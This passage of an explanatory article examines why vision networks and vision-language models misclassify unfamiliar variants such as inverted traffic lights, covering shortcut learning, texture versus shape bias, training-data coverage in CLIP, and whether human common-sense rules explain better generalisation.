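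Error consistency counts two observers as agreeing when both are wrong on the same picture, even if one takes a blurred cat for a dog and the other takes it for a bottle. Xu and colleagues therefore added misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement between people.

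The ranking depended on how hard the pictures were for people, as measured by the pictures' OOD score. On moderately hard pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did. On very hard ones, vision-language models and vision transformers matched people's errors about equally well, and convolutional networks matched them least. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

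So a network that matches people well on mildly altered pictures may not do so on badly altered ones. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good match either. The vision transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on clean pictures, but their mistakes on moderately hard ones were the least like people's.

People's errors also changed with difficulty, and were more alike on moderately hard pictures than on very hard ones. On the moderately hard ones, people tended to get the same pictures wrong and fairly often gave the same wrong answer, as if something in the picture had misled them. Many drivers might therefore make the same mistake about a mildly confusing traffic light, while their guesses about a nearly invisible one would vary more.

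Xu and colleagues leave open whether the differences between types of network come from their design or their training. CLIP was trained on a different task and on far more pictures than a typical convolutional network. Four commercial models closed the gap with people in Athreya and Malladi's later test with silhouettes.

### Pictures that divide the networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used pictures made to provoke disagreement. They studied "robust" classifiers, which are networks trained to keep the same answer when someone makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels. Changes that small hardly ever affect what a person sees, so this training removes one obvious difference between networks and people. They asked whether it also makes networks sort unfamiliar pictures as people do.

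The researchers paired four robust classifiers with one another and chose two categories for each pair, such as lion and race car. A program then generated pictures and repeatedly adjusted them to find ones that the first classifier confidently called a lion and the second confidently called a race car. This produced 1,008 strange but object-like pictures. Sixty people each judged a share of the pictures, choosing between the same two categories with no time limit. Each picture was judged by ten people.

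The four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made to divide them. The average had to be about 50%, because two of the networks gave opposite answers on each picture and a person always agreed with exactly one of them. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. People were not guessing, since the majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

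The fairer figures come from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the pictures, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Two observers guessing between two options would agree half the time, so the classifiers' agreement with people was 17.3 percentage points above chance, a little over half the 31.3 points for agreement between people.

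Across the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between how often a network agreed with people and its size, accuracy on ordinary pictures or resistance to tampering. The networks agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the pictures. By contrast, the 2021 study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that even very different networks tend to make the same errors. The choice of pictures probably explains much of this difference, because Reznik and colleagues had searched for pictures on which robust networks disagree.

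For the same reason, 67.3% is not an estimate of how often networks and people would agree about ordinary photographs or traffic lights. The 17 networks are specialised image classifiers from a public ranking of early 2025, not large vision-language models. The generated pictures also have no correct answer. If most people see a lion and a network classifies the picture as a race car, the network differs from people but is not wrong in the way a car is when it mistakes a red light for green.

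## Why do networks fail on variants of things they know?

A network can classify every ordinary traffic light correctly and still misclassify an inverted one, because ordinary lights do not determine which features it should rely on. The same failure occurs in a classifier with only two inputs, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to tell red lights from green ones. The label y is +1 for red and −1 for green. For each light, the classifier receives a colour cue, x₁ = y, and a position cue, x₂ = 3y, which is positive when the top lamp is lit and negative when the bottom one is. The position cue is three times as large, perhaps because moving the bright spot changes more of the picture than changing its colour does. All the training lights are upright, so the two cues always have the same sign.

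The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability of red, so a positive score means red and a negative one means green. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. With the standard measure of error, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), each step is:

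(w₁, w₂) ← (w₁, w₂) + η q y (x₁, x₂)

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong answer. The product y(x₁, x₂) is (1, 3) for a red training light and −1 × (−1, −3), which is also (1, 3), for a green one. Every step therefore adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the weights, so the position weight stays three times as large as the colour weight however long training lasts. With a step size of 1, the first step gives weights of (0.5, 1.5), because q starts at one half.

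With these weights, a standard red light scores 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, and the classifier gives red a probability of about 99%. A horizontal red light has no top or bottom lamp, so its position cue is 0 and its score is 0.5. The classifier still labels it red, but with a probability of 62%. An inverted red light has a position cue of −3, so its score is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the classifier gives green a probability of about 98%.

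Nothing in the training data penalised this solution. Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 5 give exactly the same scores on upright lights, as three examples show:

| Weights (colour, position) | Standard red light | Horizontal red light | Inverted red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 99% red | 99% red | 99% red |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 99% red | 62% red | 98% green |
| (0, 1.67) | 99% red | 50% red | 99% green |

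Tests on upright lights would show no difference between these classifiers. Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights in the middle row because they have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that give a score of 5. This preference for small weights is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, and it does not depend on what traffic lights mean.

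The example proves that the failure can arise without any fault in the labels or the training. But real networks have millions of weights and have to extract their own cues from pixels, so it takes experiments to find out whether they fail in this way.

### Shortcuts in real networks

Lamp position is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. They also pointed to related findings in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, which suggest that animals and people learn shortcuts too. The colour-blind visitor to Tipperary Hill would make the same mistake as the classifier because both rely on lamp position.

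Low training error doesn't rule out a shortcut. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot-control model that learned from camera images alone, without written instructions for its tasks. Its training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model that did get the instructions, so details such as the lighting or background must often have been enough to predict the right action. In a simulator whose scenes looked different, the model without instructions almost never succeeded. The missing instructions may explain some of that failure, since a robot that has not been told its task will rarely complete it.

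Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for shortcuts in pictures by finding out how little of each picture a network needs. Their program, described in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, covers up pixels in stages, each time choosing those that matter least to the network's confidence. It ends with a small set of pixels that still produces the original answer. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, about 9% of a picture was enough on average for 90% confidence.

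Many of these pixels lay along the borders of the pictures, away from the object. For a pizza, they mostly showed the shape of the plate and the table around it. For a traffic light and a street sign, they included patches of sky, so Carter and colleagues advised checking self-driving car software for this problem.

They ran a stricter test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, keeping only 5% of each picture's pixels. ResNet18, a common type of network, classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, about the same as its score on whole pictures. Four people who sorted 100 of the reduced pictures averaged 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and the roughly 94% that people score on whole pictures.

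The experiment shows that a few pixels can be enough, but not that the network makes no use of the rest. A network that recognises a traffic light from the sky alone may still use the lamps when they are visible. The choice of pixels may also convey information, because the program that chose them had access to the whole picture and to the network's answer. When Carter and colleagues picked the 5% of pixels at random, networks trained on whole pictures did no better than chance.

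They also trained a second ResNet18 with the same design and training pictures but a different random starting point. It classified whole pictures just as well as the first network, but it classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. The two networks had evidently learned to rely on different details, like two rows of the table above. Carter and colleagues concluded that the training pictures do little to determine the best way of classifying them.

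A traffic light can also be the shortcut. In the UrbanCars test set, a model has to tell city cars, such as compacts, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture is a composite that places a car in front of an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that associates traffic lights with cities may mistake a pickup next to one for a city car.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars and scored each by its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Three of the models scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%, although their accuracies on ImageNet were all between 83% and 85%. With only two possible answers, 31.2% is worse than guessing at random, so something in those pictures, presumably the surroundings, misled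 the model.

### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about the inductive bias of vision networks is that they recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. It comes from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises the experiment, in which a program combined the outline from one picture with the surface from another, for instance an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. People mostly identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture.

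*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score for such tests:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures where the network's answer matches the shape, and N_texture is the number where it matches the texture. If a network names the shape of 20 pictures, the texture of 60 and something else for 120, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60) = 0.25. The calculation excludes the 120 pictures, so a network that usually recognises neither cue can have the same score as one that always recognises one of them.

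Burgert and colleagues found three faults in the experiment. First, the "texture" carried over colours and pieces of outline from the original picture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also illustrates this. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

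A later study removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures, some intact and some edited, and people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on pictures with the texture smoothed away, and 83% on pictures cut into a coarse grid and shuffled. With a finer grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. So this network depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear, and much less on texture than the earlier work suggested.

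The two kinds of test can give different results for the same classifier. The two-cue classifier above still classifies a standard red light correctly if the position cue is removed, and also if the colour cue is removed, when it scores 4.5. A removal test would therefore suggest that it works well when either cue is removed, even though it misclassifies every inverted light. An inverted light puts the cues in conflict instead of removing one, as a horizontal light does, so the older type of test is more relevant to inverted lights despite its faults.

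*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture in conflict tests, which use pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Networks whose training also drew on language followed shape markedly more often. The size of the preference for texture remains uncertain if the texture cues still contain pieces of shape, as they did in 2019.

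### Missing data

One explanation for all these failures is that the training pictures lack examples that would rule out the shortcut. In the two-cue example, if one of a hundred training lights were inverted, it would account for about 86% of the total error at weights of (0.5, 1.5). Further training would then raise the colour weight and lower the position weight until the classifier also labelled inverted lights correctly.

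More training pictures do not help a network with new combinations if they only repeat old ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on controlled images, such as digits in different colours. The networks learned from some pairings of digit and colour, then had to name both in pairings they had not seen. In one experiment, each feature had three values, and each value appeared in only one training pairing. Even with four times as many training pictures, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on the new pairings.

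That result was close to inevitable, because if every 3 in the training set is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can name the digit from the colour and the colour from the digit. Adding more red 3s doesn't change that. But when the training set covered more than three-quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the remaining ones rose above 90% on most of the datasets.

Uselis and colleagues also found out what changes inside a network as the variety increases. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers. With enough variety, this list came close to being a sum of two parts, one for each feature. If a traffic-light network worked like this, its list for a green horizontal light would equal

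green vertical + red horizontal − red vertical

and it could read a green horizontal light without ever having trained on one. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the sum is exact and the parts are independent of one another, two pairings for each value are enough to get all the others right.

The same holds for objects and viewpoints. A network that has learned one model of car from the front and another from the side may fail to recognize the first from the side. Training on more pairings of car and viewpoint, with the same total number of pictures, makes the network better at pairings it wasn't trained on and slightly worse at those in the training set.

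People get such variety without trying. A child sees few rooms and objects, but from many angles and in all kinds of light, whereas a web collection typically has one photograph of each scene. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) used computer-generated rooms to imitate the child's experience. They varied the lighting, the materials or the viewpoint, divided each kind of variation into five sets, and always kept one set back for testing. They used the same number of training pictures throughout.

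| What was new in the test | Accuracy after training on one set | Accuracy after training on four sets | Four sets, with a network that also used the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% | 94% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 83% |

New viewpoints, the change most like turning a traffic light on its side, remained the hardest even after training on four sets. A similar test with photographs of toys gave the same result, with accuracy rising from 46% to 75% on new viewpoints and from 36% to 96% on new materials.

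The last column should be read with some caution. The surroundings helped because they were informative in these rooms, where a desk usually stands near a chair. On UrbanCars, the surroundings mislead a model. The study also shows only that networks benefit from pictures more like a child's experience, and people's skill may have other sources as well.

### Inductive bias

The other explanation is that networks favour patterns that a person would reject. In the two-cue example, an engineer could multiply the colour cue by ten before training. Gradient descent would then give weights in the ratio 10 to 3, and the classifier would read inverted lights correctly without having trained on any. The rescaling would change how strongly the classifier relies on each cue without adding any information to the data.

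Real networks behave similarly. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when the fine grid broke up local shapes, compared with 28% for the same design with basic training. Carter and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels in every picture, which makes it risky for a network to depend on any particular few. Their ResNet18's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on ordinary pictures (from 95.2% to 94.2%) but rose by about five on noisy or blurred ones (from 75.1% to 80.4%).

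Neither result completely separates the effect of bias from the effect of data, because both interventions also add some variety to the training pictures. Modern recipes train on many cropped or recoloured copies of each picture, and hiding pixels also creates new pictures. Changing only the network's design can make little difference. When Uselis and colleagues replaced their convolutional network with a vision transformer, the transformer was no better at new pairings.

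The two explanations, bias and missing data, are hard to separate because they depend on each other. A learner's bias matters only when the data fit more than one rule, and missing data do harm only if the learner then picks a wrong one. One could see a person's knowledge that red means stop as a better starting bias.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about larger training sets. If missing data are the main problem, a network should improve on a variant once its training includes that variant or enough related ones, while adding more pictures like those it already has should help little. If bias is the main problem, errors should persist even with huge training sets, as long as the shortcut works for nearly all the pictures. Changing how networks learn would then help more than adding pictures.

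### Have web-scale models already seen the test?

CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned web pictures, is the main test case because researchers can train their own versions on public data and control which pictures are included. CLIP recognises objects in drawings, which ImageNet mostly lacks, much better than older networks do, but this may just be because its training set contained many drawings.

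In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took about 200 million pictures from the web and ImageNet and removed the roughly 8.3 million that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8% when it was trained on the rest. A network trained on ImageNet alone that did as well on photographs would score roughly 14% on the sketches, judging by the usual relationship between the two scores. Close matches therefore could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

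A partly overlapping team then found a gap in this argument. Removing training sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves cartoons, paintings and sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 11 million drawings and other artistic renditions remained in the training data after a similar clean-up for six tests at once. They trained a program to recognise such pictures and built a set of 57 million natural photographs with almost none of them. CLIP trained on this set had 17.8% accuracy on renditions, compared with 39.6% when trained on an equally large random sample of web pictures.

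In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the intermediate case, in which a model has trained on other styles of picture but not on sketches. The table shows results from all three studies, but they used different test pictures, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Training pictures | Accuracy on drawings |
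|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023 | Web pictures and ImageNet | 50.2% |
| | The same without close matches to the test | 44.8% |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024 | Random web pictures | 39.6% |
| | Natural photographs only | 17.8% |
| Kempf and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| | Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| | All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

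Together, the studies suggest that CLIP generalises, but less far than its early results implied. Other styles closed a little under half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. Even that may overstate how far it generalises, because the other styles included quick doodles, which are similar to sketches.

The results also fit the missing-data explanation better than the view that a larger training set is enough. In the 2024 study, a CLIP model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most sets of renditions as a model trained on mixed web pictures. This ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Replacing 16 million of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one percentage point. Photographs still helped models learn about renditions, since models trained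 on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Partial exposure can even reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the possible answers to the training data, but none of the objects in the test, accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. When they added sketches of unrelated objects instead, it rose to 36.9%. They suspect that the first set of sketches had taught the model a new shortcut, which was to assume that any sketch must show one of the objects it had seen sketched. Similarly, if a company's only pictures of horizontal traffic lights showed red ones, its network could learn to treat every horizontal light as red.

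CLIP handles new combinations of familiar objects much better. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test pictures whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP models matched these pictures to captions about as well as they matched pictures of familiar combinations. Their success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' training counts, which for two objects is the square root of the counts multiplied together. If one object appeared a million times and the other a hundred times, the mean is only 10,000, so a rare object lowers performance on the pair even when the other object is common.

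Some of these combinations may have been less new than they seemed, because an object counted as present only if the caption mentioned it, and captions often omit background objects. Still, the result fits the Tesla that detected traffic lights on the back of a lorry. Both objects are common, and an unusual pairing need not make either hard to recognise. An inverted light is unfamiliar in a different way, because its parts are in the wrong order, and Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations of whole objects.

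### When more data strengthen the shortcut

Training on a larger web collection could make models worse at handling a familiar thing with one part changed. Vo and colleagues, who found that leading vision-language models failed on pictures of five-legged dogs, chose 91 well-known animals for that test because the models' training data must have included them, and descriptions of their legs, many times. Each additional example of an ordinary dog strengthens the association between dogs and four legs. A model can then answer from memory and be right nearly every time, except when the picture has been altered.

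Language is a particularly strong source of such shortcuts. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models that judge the sentiment of video clips from the picture, the sound and a transcript of the speech. On clips where the transcript conflicted with the picture and sound, the models followed the text 53% to 65% of the time, although they got 63% to 73% of those clips right once the text was removed. So they could often have answered correctly from the picture and sound, but followed the text instead. Larger language models were not consistently better, but the paper tested only models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, a range far too narrow to show what happens in the largest models of late 2026.

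In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the problem to last. Many vision-language models connect a vision network to a language model through a small adapter, which translates the vision network's lists of numbers into the language model's. They show that an exact linear translation, one that only scales and adds the numbers, requires the relationships between concepts to match in both networks. If king minus man equals queen minus woman in the language model, the same must hold in the vision network for pictures of kings, men, queens and women.

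In a test of 15,455 analogies, every text model had the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The paper attributes the mismatch to a real difference between pictures and text, so more data of the same kinds would not remove it. In another experiment, a combined vision and text model failed to recognise a concept that both of its halves knew, because the concept was missing from the paired pictures and text used to join them.

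A perfect linear translation is mathematically impossible, but a model may work without one. Its later layers can correct for a rough translation, and training on more varied pairs could fill in missing concepts. Gideoni and colleagues found fewer failures in models whose vision and language parts matched better. This supports their account but doesn't prove that the mismatch causes the failures.

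Sarridis and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on size. They measured how closely size and accuracy rise together across 194 models, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In CelebA, the test with a single misleading cue, models identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The cue is gender, because blonde hair is correlated with being a woman in these photographs.

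| | ImageNet | CelebA: one misleading cue | UrbanCars: two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ordinary pictures, but model size made almost no difference on pictures with two misleading cues, where larger training sets still helped. When only model size changed, the larger model scored on average 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars, though it did better on UrbanCars about as often as it did worse.

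The selection of pictures seemed to matter even more than their number. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but some of it probably came from other ways in which the makers of the filtered set had enriched it. The models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, so this evidence also doesn't cover the largest current systems, which are much bigger.

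However, the best models in Li and colleagues' study matched or beat people on distortions designed to be rare on the web, which is hard to explain by training on similar pictures alone. But these were degraded images, and skill with them may not carry over to altered objects.

*OODBench* (2026) points out that most makers of the strongest commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has already seen a given variant. If such a model reads an inverted traffic light correctly, it may have worked out the answer from colour, or its training set may have included photographs of the one on Tipperary Hill.

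## Do common-sense rules explain where people do better?

According to one hypothesis, people handle unfamiliar signals better than networks because they apply general common-sense rules when nothing in memory matches, whereas networks rely on resemblance to their training pictures. At an inverted traffic light, for example, a driver can reason that red means stop wherever the red lamp is. Other such rules are that only one lamp is lit at a time and that someone put the light there to direct traffic. Ilievski and colleagues take a similar view of human learning in general. They think people can learn from a few examples largely because they start with strong common-sense assumptions about how objects and other people behave, and because they reason about causes, while statistical systems rely on correlations.

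If the hypothesis is right, people who hold a suitable rule should do better on new cases than people who don't, and giving a machine rules should bring its performance closer to people's. People should also make predictable mistakes when their rules are wrong, as drivers did when they assumed that an unfamiliar arrow's colour had its usual meaning.

### Simple rules, similarity and abstract rules

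"Common sense" could refer to several mental processes. In a review of the psychology, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) distinguish three ways people extend what they know to new objects. People can use a simple rule to sort things by one or two features, such as assigning every face with a small nose to family A. They can also go by similarity, comparing a new face with all the faces they remember and picking the family it resembles most. Finally, they can use an abstract rule, which is about relations and so can apply to things that share no features with the earlier ones. For instance, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in the pattern ABA can recognise the pattern in syllables they have never heard.

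Rules about what a thing is for are abstract in the same sense, and they are the rules that matter most for traffic lights. The table shows what each process would lead a driver to do, as inferred from the three accounts rather than observed in an experiment.

| Unusual light | Simple rule: "red means stop" | Similarity to remembered lights | Abstract rule: "someone put this here to direct traffic" |
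|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, red lamp lit | Stop | Stop or go, depending on whether colour or position counts for more | Stop, since whoever installed it would expect drivers to go by colour |
| Dark | No answer | Carry on, if it mostly resembles lights that are out of use | Take care, since it should be directing traffic and isn't |
| On a lorry, red lamp lit | Stop (wrong) | Stop, unless the surroundings count for a lot | Drive on, since nobody put it there to direct traffic |
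| Fourth, white lamp lit | No answer | Do whatever the most similar known signal requires | Slow down and look for clues to its meaning |

The simple rule is enough for the inverted light but gives the wrong answer at the lorry, where a driver has to know what a traffic light is for. People take purpose into account when they classify objects. Ilievski and colleagues cite work by the linguist William Labov, in which people might call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether they imagined soup or flowers in it.

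### How experiments tell rules from similarity

People can reach the right answer by using a rule or by judging similarity, so researchers look for cases where the two lead to different responses. Suppose someone learns that a grey patch of brightness 4 belongs to category A and one of brightness 6 to category B, then sees one of brightness 9. If they judge by similarity, they should be rather unsure, because the new patch is far from both examples. If they have learned the rule "B is brighter than A", they should find it the easiest patch of all to classify.

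*Rule-based generalization and peak shift* says that animals typically respond most strongly to something close to what they trained on, and less strongly to things further away. It says that people often do best at the extremes, on the items least like the ones they learned from, which implies that they have learned a relation. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* notes that some researchers think only humans can generalise by rule.

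A similar test for traffic lights would use increasingly strange designs with clear colours. Drivers who rely only on colour should do equally well on all of them, while drivers who rely on resemblance to familiar lights should do worse as the designs get stranger.

### A Bayesian model of learning from examples

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed a model that includes both rules and similarity. A learner starts with a set of concepts that might be the right one, and with a prior probability for each, which expresses how plausible it seemed beforehand. The learner then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

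P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

Here h is a concept, X is the set of examples, P(h) is the prior probability, and P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is the right concept. If the examples are a random sample from a concept that covers |h| items, each has probability 1/|h|, so n examples have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. A concept that doesn't cover all the examples has a likelihood of zero.

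Suppose a visitor from a place without traffic lights wants to know what counts as one. A narrow concept, "three lamps in a column with red on top", covers 10 designs. A broad one, "any set of coloured lamps that directs traffic", covers those 10 and 90 others. The visitor sees three examples that fit both concepts. If they are a random sample of traffic lights, their likelihood is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand, under the narrow concept and (1/100)³, or one in a million, under the broad one. The evidence favours the narrow concept by 1,000 to 1, because if the broad concept were correct, three random examples would be unlikely to all come from the 10 designs the narrow one covers.

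But if all three examples come from one country, they are not a random sample of designs. A country usually uses one standard everywhere, so the visitor would have seen upright lights there whichever concept was right. The likelihoods are then equal, so the examples don't change the visitor's initial belief in the broad concept, which the table assumes was 99%.

| Examples seen | Probability of the broad concept, random sample | Probability of the broad concept, one country |
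|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 9% | 99% |

With only two concepts, these are also the probabilities the visitor would give that an inverted light is a traffic light. A reasonable person who sees the same three examples can therefore be nearly certain either way, depending on what they believe about where the examples came from. A network usually receives only the pictures and the labels, without information about where they came from, even when the engineers know that their cars filmed only one city.

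In the model, "red means stop" and "the top lamp means stop" have equal likelihoods however many upright lights the learner sees, so only the prior can favor one over the other. For the two-cue classifier described earlier, the preference for small weights acted as the prior. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all statistical learners perform equally well on average across all possible kinds of data, assuming no prior knowledge.

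A learner who considers many overlapping concepts at once generalizes much like someone who goes by similarity. The less a new item resembles the examples, the fewer of the concepts that cover them also include it, so the probability that it belongs with them falls gradually. As random examples accumulate, the smallest concept that fits them takes nearly all the probability, and the boundary becomes as sharp as a rule's.

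The model's weakness is that a researcher has to supply the concepts and priors. It shows how much a good prior can help, but does not explain how a driver came to think that colour matters more than position.

### New drawings from a single example

There is good evidence that people share such priors, at least about shapes. For *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, researchers designed eight abstract shapes, each a body with up to five parts such as spikes or twirls. Seventeen people saw the shapes one at a time and, for each one, drew twelve new objects from the same category without copying the original, producing 1,632 drawings in total.

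Fifteen other people then sorted 320 of the drawings by the shape that had inspired them. They got 86% right, compared with 12.5% expected by guessing. Even for the drawings least like the original, they got 79% right. The drawings were also distinguishable from sloppy copies: another group saw pairs made up of one of these drawings and a deliberate copy, and picked out the copy 95% of the time.

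People evidently agreed about which features of a shape they had to keep. When a shape had straight edges, they nearly always drew straight edges. On average, people could match 71% of a shape's area to parts of a drawing based on it, but only 18% to parts of a drawing based on another shape. When the researchers swapped the most distinctive parts of two objects, the objects seemed to swap categories.

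The experiment measures whether people make the same guesses, not whether those guesses are right, because an invented shape has no true category. Agreement is still useful for road signals, since the person who designs a new traffic light and the driver who has to read it are both people. The experiment may also help explain how a driver would recognise an inverted light as a traffic light, because turning it over leaves all its parts intact. Some participants seem to have rearranged a shape's parts in their drawings without changing its category, although the researchers could check the order of the parts in only 30% of their comparisons. However, nothing in the drawing task resembles reading which lamp is lit.

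The researchers argue that people infer a "generative model", an idea of the process that could have produced the shape. The task does not show that people used a rule they could have put into words.

### Puzzle solvers who could state their rule

Nam and McClelland looked for rules more directly in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021). They taught 271 adults with little or no experience of Sudoku to find the digit for one marked cell in a simplified version of the puzzle. A tutorial explained the method with one example but didn't say that the method was general. Each person then practised on 25 similar puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and took a test of 64 puzzles. In the test, the researchers changed the digits, the position of the marked cell, or whether the solution depended on a row or a column.

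Only 88 people, about a third, learned to solve the practice puzzles consistently. They coped well with changes such as new digits, which they could use at once, but did less well with some others. They had also learned quickly, usually in sudden jumps within about ten puzzles. Most could give a valid description of their method afterwards. Those who succeeded tended to have more education, especially in basic school mathematics.

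This fits the hypothesis that a rule helps people with new cases, but the evidence is a correlation. Schooling may teach people to look for general rules, or people who are good at puzzles may stay at school longer. People might also be able to describe a method because they have already mastered it. The infants who recognised ABA patterns had no schooling, so at least some abstract rules don't depend on it.

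Nam and McClelland gave the same puzzles to a neural network designed for Sudoku. The network needed far more practice than people did. Once trained, it handled every change its designers had allowed for perfectly, whereas people's performance dropped slightly. But it failed completely at a change the designers had not allowed for, presumably the change of digits, since the design treats all positions in the grid alike.

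Most traffic-light detectors are in a similar position. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere in the picture, so what it learns about a light on the left also applies to one on the right. Engineers built that rule into the standard design but included no corresponding rule for a light turned on its side, which may partly explain why rotation hurt Lu and colleagues' detectors so much.

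Two-thirds of the adults in the experiment did not learn the rule, even with a tutorial and 25 explained examples. Comparing a network with only the third who learned it would make people look much better at generalising than they are on average.

### When people's rules are too simple

People also stick to rules that don't work. Thalmann and Schulz describe a 2014 experiment in which humans and rats learned to sort patterns into two categories. In one version, a single feature decided the category. In the other, the learner had to weigh two features together, so no simple rule worked. Humans and rats learned both versions. When they then saw new patterns, the rats did about as well as before in both versions, but the humans did much worse in the version without a simple rule, apparently because they had tried to use one anyway. In another study of this kind, about a third of the participants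 relied on a rule even though it clearly didn't fit the categories.

People show the same preference when they learn how one quantity depends on another. They learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to treat a curve as a straight line. They also struggle to ignore a feature that used to matter. Thalmann and Schulz contrast this with AI systems, which can shift to whichever features reduce their error once they receive the right training signal. A driver who has relied on lamp position for years might therefore adapt more slowly to a town with inverted lights than a retrained network would.

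Experience also changes how people generalise. They tend to start with a simple rule, then gradually rely more on similarity to examples they have seen repeatedly. If this applies to driving, a learner may recite "red means stop", while a driver with thirty years' experience mostly reacts to a familiar sight and needs the rule only when something looks odd. The experienced driver could then be slower to notice that a light is upside down. This is speculation, because the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that used artificial objects and lasted hours at most, and because experienced drivers still know the rule.

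The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. People do well on new cases when a simple rule about an obvious feature happens to be right, as with a red lamp in an inverted housing. They do worse when the right answer depends on a combination of features, as with an arrow whose meaning varies with its colour and whether it flashes.

### Giving machines the rules

If machines do worse than people because they lack common-sense rules, they should improve when engineers supply those rules. Two systems that read road signs, but not traffic lights, can be used to check this.

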